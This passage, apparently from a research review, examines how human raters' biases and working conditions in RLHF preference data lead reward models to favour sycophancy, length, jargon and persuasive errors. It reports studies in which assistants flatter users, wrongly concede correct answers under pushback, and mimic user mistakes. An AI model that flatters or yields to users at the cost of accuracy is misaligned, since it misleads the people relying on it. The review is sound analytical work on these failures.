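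In all three experiments, participants gave higher quality ratings to replies that took their side. On a seven-point scale, the difference was 0.64 and 0.90 points in the two experiments with imagined disputes and 0.46 in the one with real disputes. Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more. In the live chats, they rated it 0.43 points higher for competence and 0.45 higher for integrity, and rated their willingness to use it again 0.61 points higher.

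The confidence interval that Cheng and colleagues report implies that quality ratings in the live chats had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings were roughly normal, a half-point difference means that a random rating of the sycophantic model would beat a random rating of the other model about 59% of the time. That is close to the 60% preference in the worked example above, which was enough for training to make agreement far more common. The comparison is loose because the two ratings come from different people, some of whom rate more generously than others.

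The effects on participants' own judgement were larger. After sycophantic replies, people rated themselves 1.04 to 2.04 points more in the right, again on a seven-point scale, and 0.49 to 1.45 points less willing to apologise or make amends. Some participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the dispute, and half of those who had read sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault in it, compared with three quarters of the rest. The experiments recorded intentions and letters but did not track what participants did afterwards. A developer who collected only quality ratings would see those ratings improve but miss the harm to participants' judgement and willingness to make amends.

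It is less clear what the participants disliked. The non-sycophantic model in the live chats was instructed to treat the user's conduct as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to the earlier preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. Participants may have disliked being condemned, which wouldn't show that they prefer flattery to plain advice. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because people often read neutral replies as approval.

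Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, included intermediate levels of sycophancy. They instructed one version of GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy first, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, and left a fourth, the default, unchanged. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions such as a four-day week with one of the versions. In another, 198 people used one to improve their emails. When a simulated user kept pushing back on factual questions, the accuracy-first version answered 81.9% correctly, the default 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

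Participants nevertheless found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than any other, and less trustworthy than the default. The sycophantic versions scored no better than the default, which already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one test. As with tone, people gave lower ratings when the model departed from its usual manner in one direction, but hardly higher ones when it moved in the other. With only about 50 people per version in each study, though, a small gain from extra flattery could have gone undetected.

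The effects on what people did were mostly too small to detect. Participants changed their opinions about equally often whichever version they talked to, and their final emails were of similar quality according to an AI grader. People who talked to the accuracy-first version were more likely than those who used the default to end up less confident in their opinion.

When people could compare AIs directly, most did prefer the sycophantic one. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked the one they would most like to go on talking to. The sycophantic AI got 54.6% of the votes, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than other participants to say it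 gave the most useful advice. This design is closer to RLHF than separate ratings are, because RLHF also relies on comparisons, but participants were choosing which AI to keep talking to rather than which answer was better.

Both conditions for exploitation hold here, since the error favours agreement and the policy can often detect the user's opinion from the prompt. These experiments leave open whether paid raters make the same error, because the participants were judging replies about their own conduct, opinions or writing, or imagining that they were. Users who vote on replies are in the same position, but a paid rater reading about a stranger's quarrel has less reason to feel flattered. The results therefore support concern about user ratings more strongly than concern about paid ones.

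### Friendliness, length and position

At least for advice on a quarrel, people responded far more to whose side the reply took than to how warm it sounded. In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues also varied whether the reply sounded like a close friend or a machine. After correction for multiple comparisons, this made no significant difference to quality ratings, and it only slightly changed how sycophancy affected trust in the model's integrity.

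In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, when an AI had written all the replies. Participants rated the supposedly human replies 0.64 points higher for quality. A policy can't exploit this strong bias because it doesn't control the label. In ordinary preference data, both answers come from models, so the label doesn't favour either.

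The evidence on length from Hosking and colleagues is only correlational. Raters gave longer outputs higher scores, up to the point where the outputs began to repeat themselves. The experiment did not vary length while holding content fixed, and longer answers may simply contain more of what the prompt asked for. A policy can control how much it writes, but this experiment can't show whether raters overvalue length.

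Position can strongly influence a choice between identical options. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a classic experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none of them mentioned position as a reason. The effect can disappear when the options differ. In the experiment with three AIs, participants were no more likely to choose the one they had tried first.

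If the developer shuffles the answers, each one appears on a rater's favoured side of the screen half the time. Even a strong preference for one side then becomes random error, which a policy cannot exploit to raise its score.

### Ratings without a settled opinion

Sometimes raters have no opinion to distort. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on sixty years of survey research which found that people will answer questions they have no view on, often to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In other cases people make up a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind, which varies with the wording of the question and the day. Ghafouri and colleagues call these constructed preferences and think they still carry some information, whereas non-attitudes carry none.

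A single rating doesn't reveal which kind it is, so Ghafouri and colleagues propose checks for consistency:

- Temporal consistency: does the rater give the same item a similar rating on another occasion? Large changes suggest a non-attitude.
- Framing consistency: do two wordings with the same meaning get similar ratings? If not, the preference was probably constructed.
- Order consistency: does the rating survive a change in the order of presentation?
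- Cross-item consistency: does the rater take a similar position on different items that involve the same value?

They applied the first two to existing data sets in which people had rated similar items more than once. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot replies, the same person's scores for near-identical items differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of cases. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

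Ghafouri and colleagues sorted 44 cases in which the same prompt and reply had received conflicting scores, and classed 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. Because they selected only cases with conflicting scores, the percentages don't show how common either kind is among ratings in general. They also relied on their own judgement of whether an item gives people anything to have an opinion about.

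Ratings from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI are, show that framing can sway a judgement. Three pairs of requests meant the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, a rater gave 100 to a request for help with defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it. The typical rater was inconsistent by 15 points or more on over a third of similar pairs, so a few careless people can't account for the result. Demographic, political and psychological traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, which makes it difficult to screen such raters out in advance.

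In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored requests 13 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests.

Part of this link may come from the scale. A rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to give two similar requests different scores, and so counts as consistent. It is also unclear whether the remaining raters were right, since the rater with the false belief about nosebleeds would pass every one of these checks. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering raters this way produces a better reward model.

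A policy can't exploit non-attitudes much. Scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same greeting give training no consistent target and only weaken the signal from other comparisons. Constructed preferences are easier to exploit, because the wording of an answer can influence which considerations come to mind. But PluriHarms varied the user's request, which the policy doesn't write, so it doesn't show that rewording an answer sways many raters in the same direction. The leniency of inconsistent raters is more of a concern. If it is real, including their labels makes the learned penalty for harmful content too small, so a policy can earn too much reward for borderline answers.

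### Raters who defend a choice they didn't make

People may not notice when someone replaces their preference with another, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. Wu tested this in a rating task. Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and then explained some of their choices. In four cases per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs.

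Some participants praised the answer they had rejected. One had chosen an account of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant commended it as specific and accurate. Other participants gave explanations that still fitted their original choice, so they had kept some memory of it but did not object to the swap. The page showed only one answer at this stage, which made the swap harder to spot than if both had been visible. Participants who only criticised the displayed answer also counted as not having noticed the swap.

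The experiment undermines the common safeguard of asking raters for their reasons. A fluent explanation doesn't show that the rater had that reason when choosing, or even that the database holds the choice the rater made. The 91% doesn't measure how often labels are wrong, because in ordinary rating work nobody swaps the answers, and the rater's original click would already be in the data.

Wu also measured how swapped labels affect a reward model, using about 160,000 human comparisons published by Anthropic. Randomly swapping 16% of the labels halved the average gap between a small model's scores for winning and losing answers. For a larger model, it took 33%. These results roughly fit the calculation for random flips in the theory section. Reward models are usually tested on how accurately they predict raters' choices, and this accuracy changed little. With 10% of labels swapped, the small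 model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

Which labels were swapped mattered more than how many. Reversing the clearest 30% of comparisons left the signal largely intact, while reversing the closest 30% nearly destroyed it. People's preferences are probably least stable on close calls, although Wu's evidence for this comes from AI judges rather than people. Ordinary inconsistency would flip only some of these comparisons, at random. Reversing nearly all of them would take a shared error, such as a habit of choosing the more confident answer when two seem about equally good.

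### Short studies and crowd workers

The people in these experiments differ from working raters, so the effects could be larger or smaller among working raters. Participants in the preprint by Cheng and colleagues received $2.50 for a 12-minute survey or $4 for a 20-minute one. The people who scored quality for Hosking and colleagues used whatever criteria they thought important. Raters at OpenAI, by contrast, follow a guideline to mark down sycophancy, and someone may review their work. Hosking and colleagues expect that trained and properly motivated raters would make fewer of the errors they found.

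Researchers also made the contrasts between answers stronger than raters usually see, by telling models to be authoritative or timid, to flatter or to condemn. Two drafts from the same policy tend to differ much less. The direction of a bias is therefore more likely than its size to carry over to real preference data. Under heavy optimisation, even a small bias can matter, as the worked example showed. Hosking and colleagues also used models from 2023, so the error rates they found are a poor guide to current systems, though raters may still trust a confident tone.

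A short study can't detect anything that builds up over weeks of work. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that raters under sustained psychological strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional approval, and that this preference grows with the time they have spent reading distressing material. Such a bias would consistently favor comforting answers, which a policy could easily supply. So far this is a hypothesis, and testing it would require either records of raters' condition as they work or experiments that control how much distressing material they read.

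## Reports from rating work: time, pay, instructions and cheating

People who rate answers for a living face pressures that a 20-minute experiment leaves out, such as a timer on every task, a reviewer who can reject the result and a contract that can end without notice. Most of what outsiders know about these pressures comes from anonymous workers, leaked documents and a union's survey. These sources can show that a practice exists, but not how common it is. None of them documents how ratings affected a trained model, so any effect has to be inferred from how reward models learn.

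### Laboratories, vendors and reviewers

AI developers buy much of their rating work from vendors, which hire raters directly or through other firms. For Project Lily, the chain runs from OpenAI to the vendor Mercor, then to the recruitment firm Crossing Hurdles, and finally to the contractor, according to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*.

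Google's arrangement involves more companies. One of its vendors, GlobalLogic, employs some workers directly and others through at least seven staffing firms, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity. The Nation (2025) cites an estimate, from someone who works with GlobalLogic's raters, of up to 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten Google contractors. The real number isn't public.

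One vendor can also serve several rival developers. Scale AI's customers included Google, Meta and OpenAI until Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion in it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (2025). If the same raters work for competing developers, an error they share can reach several companies' models.

The developer wants ratings that reflect quality, but the firms below it compete partly on speed. A worker for Digitive, one of GlobalLogic's staffing firms, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the man in charge of rating projects for Google had warned raters at a meeting to get their times down or lose their jobs, because the firm hadn't yet won the project. Individual contractors earn money for working within the time limit and keep their jobs by passing checks. A rater at the vendor Telus described weekly quality-control tasks, and on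 OpenAI projects some contractors review the work of others. At every layer, speed and conformity are much easier to measure than quality.

The most detailed figures on working conditions also come from AWU-CWA and TechEquity, who surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They circulated the survey on social media and through worker networks, which may have attracted people with complaints. The respondents include content writers and internet safety evaluators as well as raters. The percentages therefore describe these 160 people, not rating work as a whole.

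### Time limits

In the survey, 69% of respondents had to meet an average time per task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A Telus worker described having five minutes to check whether a video broke the rules, although the video could be three hours long. A former worker for Outlier, a platform for AI training work, recalled having five minutes to read an essay, grade it and write feedback. Raters for Google made similar complaints about deadlines in interviews published by the Guardian in 2025 and summarised in Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*.

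Taking longer can cost the rater money. The Telus worker said pay covers only the estimated time. Other Telus workers reported earning $14 an hour. At that rate, a rater who spends ten minutes on a task estimated at five minutes earns $7 an hour. On some Outlier projects, a task that ran past its maximum time expired and paid nothing.

A rater in a hurry can still see whether an answer is fluent, well organised and confident, but checking its claims takes longer. Suppose a polished answer is wrong and a plainer one is right, and that raters who check the facts pick the right answer 95% of the time, while those who don't pick it 20% of the time. If 60% of raters check, the right answer wins 65% of comparisons and its learned reward is 0.62 higher than the wrong answer's. If a tighter time limit means that only 30% check, the right answer wins 42.5% of comparisons and its learned reward is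 0.30 lower.

The numbers are invented, but they show how a time limit can reverse what the reward model learns even though the raters know as much as before. Collecting more ratings doesn't correct the error, because everyone on the project has the same limit.

Time limits also affect which workers rate which tasks. AWU-CWA and TechEquity found that more than 60% of workers at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because the time was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. Passing on a task improves the data if it goes to someone with more time. If the task returns to a queue with the same limit, it may end up with someone willing to answer without checking.

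### Changing instructions and unfamiliar topics

Guidelines are meant to get raters to apply the developer's standard instead of their own, but several raters describe guidelines that are hard to follow. A Project Lily reviewer complained that the instructions keep changing and often contradict themselves, according to Tom's Hardware. Futurism reports that Google's raters also had to cope with rapid changes. A fact-checker in Florida told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about three or four revisions in quick succession, and guessed that poor instructions cause 75% of poor or unusable work. In the two groups' survey, only 14% of respondents found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear, and 36% found them very unclear.

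When a guideline changes mid-project, the preference data can contain labels from both versions. Suppose raters are first told to prefer thorough answers and later told to prefer short ones. A reward model trained on both sets of labels, with nothing marking which version each came from, will learn a mixture, and its reward for length will depend on how many labels were made under each version. Some revisions are surely improvements, such as a new rule to penalise sycophancy, but the new rule has less effect if the old labels stay in the data.

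Vague guidelines leave raters to rely on their own taste, including tastes that many of them share, such as a liking for confident answers.

Raters also judge subjects they don't know. In the survey, 46% of respondents said that at least several times a week they received tasks they lacked adequate training for. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas said that raters had to reach 97% accuracy with almost no training, using documents that didn't cover the range of AI answers they saw each day.

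Google used to encourage raters to pass on specialised answers if they lacked the expertise to judge them. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, it changed this policy in late 2024 and encouraged raters to judge the parts they understood. A rater without medical training can judge the grammar and structure of an answer about a drug, but may not notice a wrong dose. If the record stores only the winner, the reward model's training data doesn't show that the rater judged only the writing. Other raters without medical training will tend to make the same mistake, so a wrong dose will lower an answer's reward only a little, while good prose will still raise it.

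Vendors don't always use the expertise they have. One worker with a PhD said the company had recruited specialists in particular areas of biology but, except for one task, gave them the same work as everyone else.

### Pay and review

Pay for this work varies widely. The survey's median was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, while a Project Lily reviewer reported more than $50 an hour. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* reported that some of Google's contract workers earned as little as $14 an hour when its chatbot was still called Bard. TIME reported on an older study of 250 workers on platforms that AI companies use. They spent 26.8% of their time on unpaid tasks such as looking for work, and earned an average of $2.15 an hour when that time was counted.

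Hourly rates also leave out much of the insecurity. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 66% of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. Many still valued the flexible hours and being able to work from home. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* also quotes a named worker who says labelling AI-generated videos gave him the financial stability to keep freelancing as a journalist.

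A rater who can't afford to lose the job has a strong reason to give the rating that a reviewer expects, though low pay doesn't itself favour one answer over another. In the survey, 31% of respondents reported a suspension, and 88% of those received no pay while it lasted. One former Outlier worker was suspended for three months until a manager intervened, and suspected that an automated system had flagged the account without good reason.

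Reviewers can also know less than the person they review. Another former Outlier worker, an expert in business, said that a reviewer without that expertise had marked their work down. The worker said that managers often discouraged appeals and advised people to raise their average by completing more good tasks.

Review of this kind can turn honest disagreement into shared error. Suppose a rater knows that answer A is correct but expects the reviewer to prefer answer B. The rater chooses B to avoid a bad mark. The two now agree and the project's quality figures improve, but the label is wrong. Review still helps if the reviewer is right or the rater was careless. But high agreement can look like high accuracy even when raters have only learned what reviewers accept.

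### Raters who let an AI do the rating

Some contractors use AI to do work that developers buy for its human judgement. Cox obtained internal documents and spoke to three contractors on OpenAI's projects, which can include more than ten thousand people. Two of the three said people had lost their jobs or left projects for using AI. One contractor admitted using it and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using AI this way and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

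One of the documents tells reviewers not to use AI detection tools, which it calls unreliable. They look for signs such as repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, and judge the overall pattern. They must not tell the rater what made them suspicious, because the rater could then hide those signs more easily. Reviewers are also not allowed to use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation.

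Most of these signs appear in written comments. A rater who asks a chatbot which answer is better, waits a few minutes and then types a comment unaided would leave little trace. Dismissals are therefore a poor guide to how common the practice is. One worker told New Scientist that only the most careless get caught, according to HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Another had used AI for training work before being promoted to catch others who did the same. His employer used software that took screenshots at random moments, which sometimes showed a chatbot open in another tab. A third first used AI to check her work against the guidelines, because she was afraid of losing her income. These workers also wrote conversations and scenarios, so their accounts cover more than rating.

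Measured rates of cheating come from crowd workers doing tasks other than rating. In 2023, researchers estimated that AI had done 33% to 46% of the crowd work they examined, according to Equity Mates' *The people paid to train AI are outsourcing their work to AI*. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared two crowdwork websites by running the same five-minute survey on both. Participants had to be in the United States and have an approval rate above 98% for earlier work.

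| Website | Participants | Flagged for using AI | From closely related internet addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 50 | 8% | 0% |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk | 49 | 83.7% | 40.8% |

The related addresses may mean that some participants on Mechanical Turk were working together. The difference between the websites is too large to be due to chance, but each website's rate is uncertain. With only 50 people, the rate on Prolific could plausibly be from about 2% to 19%, even if the detection method made no mistakes. The participants were also answering a survey, without a guideline or reviewer like those on OpenAI's projects. The study shows that the source of workers matters a great deal, but it doesn't measure how many professional raters use AI.

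Ratings made with AI bring another model's preferences into the data. Suppose people are evenly split between a polished answer and a plain one, while a popular chatbot picks the polished one 90% of the time. If raters use this chatbot for 20% of their comparisons, the polished answer wins 58% of the time. The reward model then scores it 0.32 higher, although people have no overall preference. Hiring more raters doesn't help if they consult the same chatbot, because their ratings repeat one model's judgement. The problem also arises when developers openly use AI judges. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* warns that a trait in a judge's own answers can pass through its ratings to the model being trained, even if no human rater with that preference helped train it.

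Cox connects the contractors' use of AI with model collapse, in which models get worse after training on AI-generated text. Mark Lee, of the University of Birmingham, told New Scientist that even 10% human data can prevent collapse. But collapse results from the text a model learns from, and a preference label only marks which of two existing texts is better. In the example above, the chatbot's preference enters the reward even though people make 80% of the judgements.

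### Random and deliberately wrong choices

A fourth contractor, who has trained models for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or purposely picked the worst one. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* quotes more of the contractor's statement, including their doubt that this makes much difference, since hundreds of other people also rate answers.

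That doubt is largely justified for random choices. Suppose 80% of attentive raters would prefer the better answer. If 10% of all ratings are random, half of those still favor the better answer, and it wins 77% of comparisons. If 10% are deliberately reversed instead, it wins 74%. Both kinds of bad rating weaken the signal, but the better answer still wins most comparisons.

Like the random flips in the theory section, this mislabelling mainly weakens the penalty for blatant faults. Choosing the worst answer on every topic doesn't favour any particular kind of answer consistently enough for training to amplify it. Mislabelling would be more dangerous if many raters agreed to favour the same kind of answer, but the contractor didn't describe that.

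### Could strain shift many raters the same way?

Time limits and guidelines can bias even a calm, attentive rater. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* hypothesizes that sustained strain also pushes raters towards comforting answers.

If a share f of ratings comes from strained raters, and strain raises their probability of choosing the comforting answer by δ, the overall preference for that answer rises by f × δ. In one of the paper's illustrations, strain affects 20% of ratings and shifts them by 15 percentage points. An even split then becomes 53% to 47%, which gives the comforting answer a reward advantage of 0.12. Under the assumptions of the worked example in the theory section, training at β = 5 would raise the share of comforting answers from 30% to 44%. The paper chose these values only to show the mechanism, and nobody has measured f or δ for real rating work.

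Like other shared errors, this shift survives averaging even if raters judge independently. But raters at the same vendor may also see similar material and work similar schedules, which makes their ratings less independent. For equal groups of n raters, with a correlation of ρ between ratings in the same group, a standard formula gives the effective number of independent raters:

effective number = N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

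With a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Correlation doesn't change the average shift, but makes it harder to estimate precisely. The correlation among RLHF raters is unknown.

Most evidence that such work causes strain comes from content moderation, where people review violent or abusive material. Strain could affect preference data if the same people also compare answers, or if the conversations they rate are distressing. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 62% of respondents said their employer offered no mental health support, and only 1% had a limit on the time they spent with sensitive content. A Telus worker said that watching videos of people dying and animals being tortured had taken a huge toll. None of this shows that strain changed how the workers rated answers.

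Only companies with access to individual raters' records can test directly whether exposure to distressing material changes raters' preferences. The hypothesis would lose support if preferences stayed stable over time after accounting for changes in topic, model and guidelines. Ordinary tests of reward models could miss such a change because they often check predictions against other ratings from the same group of raters.

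*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* also proposes an audit that outsiders could run on finished models. It uses 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and cases on the border between emotional support and a safety refusal. Each model answers every prompt at least five times. The auditors measure how soon the answers offer comfort, how much they offer, and how often they suggest practical steps or professional help. Under the strain hypothesis, unconditional comfort should be concentrated in answers about trauma and loneliness, whereas a model simply trained to be warm should sound warmer across all topics.

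The planned pilot would compare three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an openly available language model, to test whether the measurements are reliable and whether a comforting style changes between stages. GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for one stage, so the pilot could also look for signs that this style passes from an AI judge to the model it helps train. The pilot couldn't trace a change in style to strained human raters. A developer could produce the same change by deliberately training its model to comfort distressed users.

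## Audits of preference data and reward models

Reports from rating work describe the conditions under which raters choose between answers, but not what a reward model learns from their choices. Outside researchers can check for bias in the preference data and reward models that some developers have published. They look for features shared by the answers raters preferred, or change one feature of an answer and measure the effect on its reward.

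### Correlations and controlled changes

A researcher can find out which features go with winning by labeling both answers in each pair for qualities such as length, politeness and accuracy, then fitting a regression, a formula that predicts the winner from the differences between the two answers. This method can use choices that raters made in real work, but features that matter to raters often occur together with features that don't. Suppose raters care only about completeness, not length, and pick the more complete answer 75% of the time. If the longer answer is also the more complete one in 80% of pairs, it wins 65% of comparisons.

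Adding completeness to the formula solves the problem only if the researcher can measure it accurately. Suppose the completeness label is wrong at random in one pair out of five. Among answers labelled as more complete, the longer ones then win 72% of the time and the shorter ones 50%, so the regression still shows an effect of length where there is none.

A controlled change can isolate a feature's effect on reward. If two versions of an answer differ only in length, any difference in their rewards must come from length. Changing only length is hard, because a language model that lengthens an answer also alters its phrasing. A protocol called RATE therefore has the language model rewrite the answer twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it. Comparing the rewards of the two rewrites removes much of the effect of the rewriting itself.

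Such a test shows what causes a high reward, but not how the reward model came to score answers that way. There are three possible sources:

- Raters prefer the feature itself, and choose the version that has it when nothing else differs.
- The feature accompanies quality in the data. Raters choose complete answers, complete answers tend to be long, and the reward model learns to score length.
- The reward model exaggerates, turning a mild preference among raters into a strong one.

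A reward model's bias toward a feature can come from a weakness of the raters only if the raters prefer the feature itself. To test for that preference, researchers need to show people the same rewritten pairs they give the reward model. If people are indifferent to the feature or dislike it, the bias must have come from other patterns in the data or from the way the reward model learned.

### What Anthropic's preference data rewarded

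Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, ran a regression on a data set of human comparisons that Anthropic had published. They took 15,000 pairs from the part of the data about helpfulness and had GPT-4 compare the answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or more assertive. Each comparison gave a value φ of +1, 0 or −1, and the regression estimated a weight α for each feature:

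P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

This model is the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward gap written as a sum over a short list of describable features. It predicted 71.3% of the raters' choices that it hadn't been fitted to, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data (roughly 72%).

Truthful answers were more likely to be preferred, and so were answers that matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences. Sharma and colleagues checked how stable this result was by leaving out a sixth of the data at a time and by removing individual features from the regression. Matching the user was always one of the strongest predictors, although assertiveness was stronger in some versions.

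No feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. In the worked example from the theory section, a 56% preference for agreement would still raise the rate of agreement from 30% to 59% at β = 5.

The regression has the advantage of using choices that went into real training, but it doesn't isolate sycophancy. GPT-4 judged which answer better matched the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs". A vegetarian who asks for a recipe is right to prefer the answer without meat, and that answer would count as a match even though it isn't sycophantic. GPT-4 also judged truthfulness, and where it missed a difference in accuracy that raters noticed, the regression could have attributed some of the effect of accuracy to other features, as happened with completeness and length. The finding is consistent with raters being biased towards answers that agree with the user,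 but it doesn't prove that they are.

### Choosing between a correction and a persuasive error

For a more direct test, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. Each prompt had three kinds of answer: a bare correction such as "I don't think that's right", a correction with an explanation, and a sycophantic answer that argued for the misconception. The researchers sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability of being true that Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, assigned to each.

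Claude 2's reward model preferred the sycophantic answer to a simple correction of the misconception 95% of the time. This is weak evidence of sycophancy, since the correction gave no reasons. When the correction included an explanation, the sycophantic answer usually lost, but it still won 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions.

The comparison deliberately favoured the sycophantic answers. Each was the best of 4,096 drafts according to the reward model behind an earlier Anthropic model, while the corrections were not selected this way. The 45% therefore measures how robust the tested reward model is to highly optimised errors, not how often it would reward ordinary ones.

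The researchers also showed crowd workers the explained corrections and the sycophantic answers, with five people judging each pair. The workers could not use the internet or otherwise check facts. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some of the statements treated as misconceptions may be true. The hardest group includes debatable ones, such as that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease.

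This experiment gives direct evidence of human error, because workers judged specific pairs and sometimes chose the wrong answer. They probably shared the misconception or found the argument for it convincing. It is unlikely that they wanted to be agreed with, since the misconception belonged to an imaginary user.

### Optimising against Claude 2's reward model

Sharma and colleagues then measured three forms of sycophancy while they optimised answers against Claude 2's reward model:

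- Feedback sycophancy: the model praises a text more if the user says they like it.
- Answer sycophancy: the model changes its answer to a factual question to fit the user's guess.
- Mimicry: the model repeats a user's mistake, such as crediting a famous poem to the wrong poet.

Answer sycophancy and mimicry fell when a reward model selected the best of up to 32 drafts, but they would have fallen further with a better reward model. When the dialogue opened with the user asking for honesty and the assistant promising it, the original reward model consistently selected less sycophantic answers. So it could detect at least some of the sycophancy but didn't penalise it enough by default.

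By contrast, feedback sycophancy and mimicry both rose during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. Mimicry thus moved in opposite directions under the same reward model, which is consistent with the covariance formula because the direction of change depends on the starting policy's answers. During training of an older 52-billion-parameter model, feedback and answer sycophancy rose, while mimicry showed no clear trend.

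In a last test, a policy instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 answers to each misconception, and the reward model chose among them. Selection made the answers more truthful overall, but about 75% of those chosen for the hardest misconceptions were still sycophantic. An ideal selector, which picks a truthful answer whenever there is one, would have reduced this to about 25%. So for roughly half of the hardest misconceptions, the reward model chose a sycophantic answer when a truthful one was available.

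Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five assistants from 2023: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions, and GPT-4 did so on 42%. These models are now outdated, and the rates don't describe current assistants.

The study also left open how much of the sycophancy came from preference data, since it was already present when Claude 2's reinforcement learning began. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured it in 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely gave up an answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did so, and that training includes imitating example answers as well as learning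 from preferences. Imitation alone may make a model more sycophantic, so sycophancy in a model does not prove that its raters favored sycophantic answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment in which imitating warm conversations, without any preference training, made five models affirm users' false beliefs about 40% more.

### Length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness

Length was one of the first biases documented in reward models. Singhal and colleagues reported in 2023 that long answers were more common among the preferred responses in preference data sets than among the rejected ones. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, this imbalance can lead reward models to treat length as a sign of quality. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) cites the same work for the observation that reward models often score long answers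 highly whether or not they are helpful.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested length and four other features with controlled changes. For each feature, they used the RATE protocol to make 100 pairs of answers in which one answer was longer, had more list formatting, used more jargon, flattered the user more, or replaced a few specific claims with many vague ones. They gave the pairs to four open reward models and three commercial models acting as judges. Three people also judged each pair by majority vote.

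The reward models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time on average, but part of this comes from the small number of votes. If 60% of people prefer one version, a majority of three will pick it only 65% of the time. A reward model that had learned people's preferences perfectly would always score that version higher, and would still disagree with the majority 35% of the time. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority more than 50% of the time, which is harder to explain this way.

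To find the source of the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the data on which all four reward models had trained. They found different explanations for the five features. When only one answer in a pair had a list, it won 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

**Lists.** The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and the reward models did so about as often as people, so raters' taste can explain this preference. The preference may not be a mistake, since lists can make an answer easier to read, but a policy that learns to use them everywhere could write choppy explanations.

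The data slightly favoured jargon, but people liked it less when nothing else about the answer changed. The winning answers probably had other merits that tended to come with jargon. The reward models favoured jargon far more often than people did, so they seem to have learned this misleading correlation and exaggerated it.

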